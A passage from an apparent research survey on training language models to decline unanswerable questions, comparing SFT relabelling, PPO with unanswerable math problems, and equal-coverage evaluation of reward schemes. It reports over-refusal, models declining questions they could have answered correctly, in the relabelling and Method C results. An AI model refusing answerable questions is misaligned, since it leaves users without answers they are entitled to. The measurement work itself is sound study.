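At early stopping, relabelling reduced wrong answers by 34.6 points and correct answers by 6.7 points. Correct answers still fell with longer training after relabelling, by 1.9 points instead of 4.2, a drop that the constant 61.8% does not reflect. About 36% of the questions in the full data set were Unknown. If the test had the same share, at least 5 points of the refusals at early stopping were on Known questions.

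The benefit could come from matching refusals to unknown facts, or just from training on "I don't know" often. Kang and colleagues separated these explanations by running SFT on TriviaQA with three sets of labels. The first gave the true answer to every question. The second gave "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, and the third gave it equally often but for randomly chosen questions. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how many of the original Llama 2 7B model's 12 answers to it were wrong.

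As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second declined more often. The third model's behaviour did not change with familiarity, so, like Method C, it declined regardless of whether it could have answered correctly. The second and third models' training data contained the same number of refusals, so only the placement of those refusals can explain the difference.

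Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, varied the training data while keeping PPO as the algorithm. They trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and made between 0% and 50% of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

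Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems. It declined 8% after PPO on answerable problems alone, and 85% when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. Adding the same 10% raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0% to 79%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached only 4%. That model declined most unanswerable problems overall only when they made up 30% of its training data.

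The effects of data and objective are especially hard to separate in this experiment. Shi and colleagues used the same reward formula throughout, but its reward for declining could never apply without unanswerable problems, so adding them also changed the rewards the model received.

Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by 5 points or less, but the researchers did not split these losses into wrong answers and unnecessary refusals. The unanswerable problems are also ones that nobody could answer, whereas Benedict has a location that the model happens not to know. The reward gives no credit for declining a question whose answer exists but is unknown to the model. Refusals on the factual test rose from 1% to 70% for Llama, but even that test includes questions nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are located.

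### Comparing arms at the same rate of refusal

When two arms decline different numbers of questions, researchers can also compare them at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. They rank the answers of the model that answers more questions by confidence, then withhold the least confident ones until both models answer the same number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this method on three models and three factual benchmarks to find where the advantage of three-level RL comes from.

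They first applied it to the models as they were before training. When confidence was based on the probability of the answer's words, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning, 84.6% were wrong. The models trained with the TruthRL reward were no better at choosing what to decline, at 84.3%. Their remaining advantage came from answering better, which lowered the error rate among answered questions by an average of 5.1 points.

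The researchers then trained the same models on the same data with GRPO and a correct-or-wrong reward, and withheld low-confidence answers afterwards. They ranked the answers with a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. At equal coverage, the error rate among answered questions averaged 1.5 points below that of three-level RL and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was also 8.1 points below R-Tuning's.

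Matching coverage removes any benefit an arm gets from declining more often, so a team that will use the models exactly as trained still needs the unmatched results. The matched comparison shows whether a reward for declining teaches the model anything that a confidence threshold could not supply. An experiment with all four arms could include this comparison without training another language model, because the arm with the correct-or-wrong reward already provides the answers to rank.
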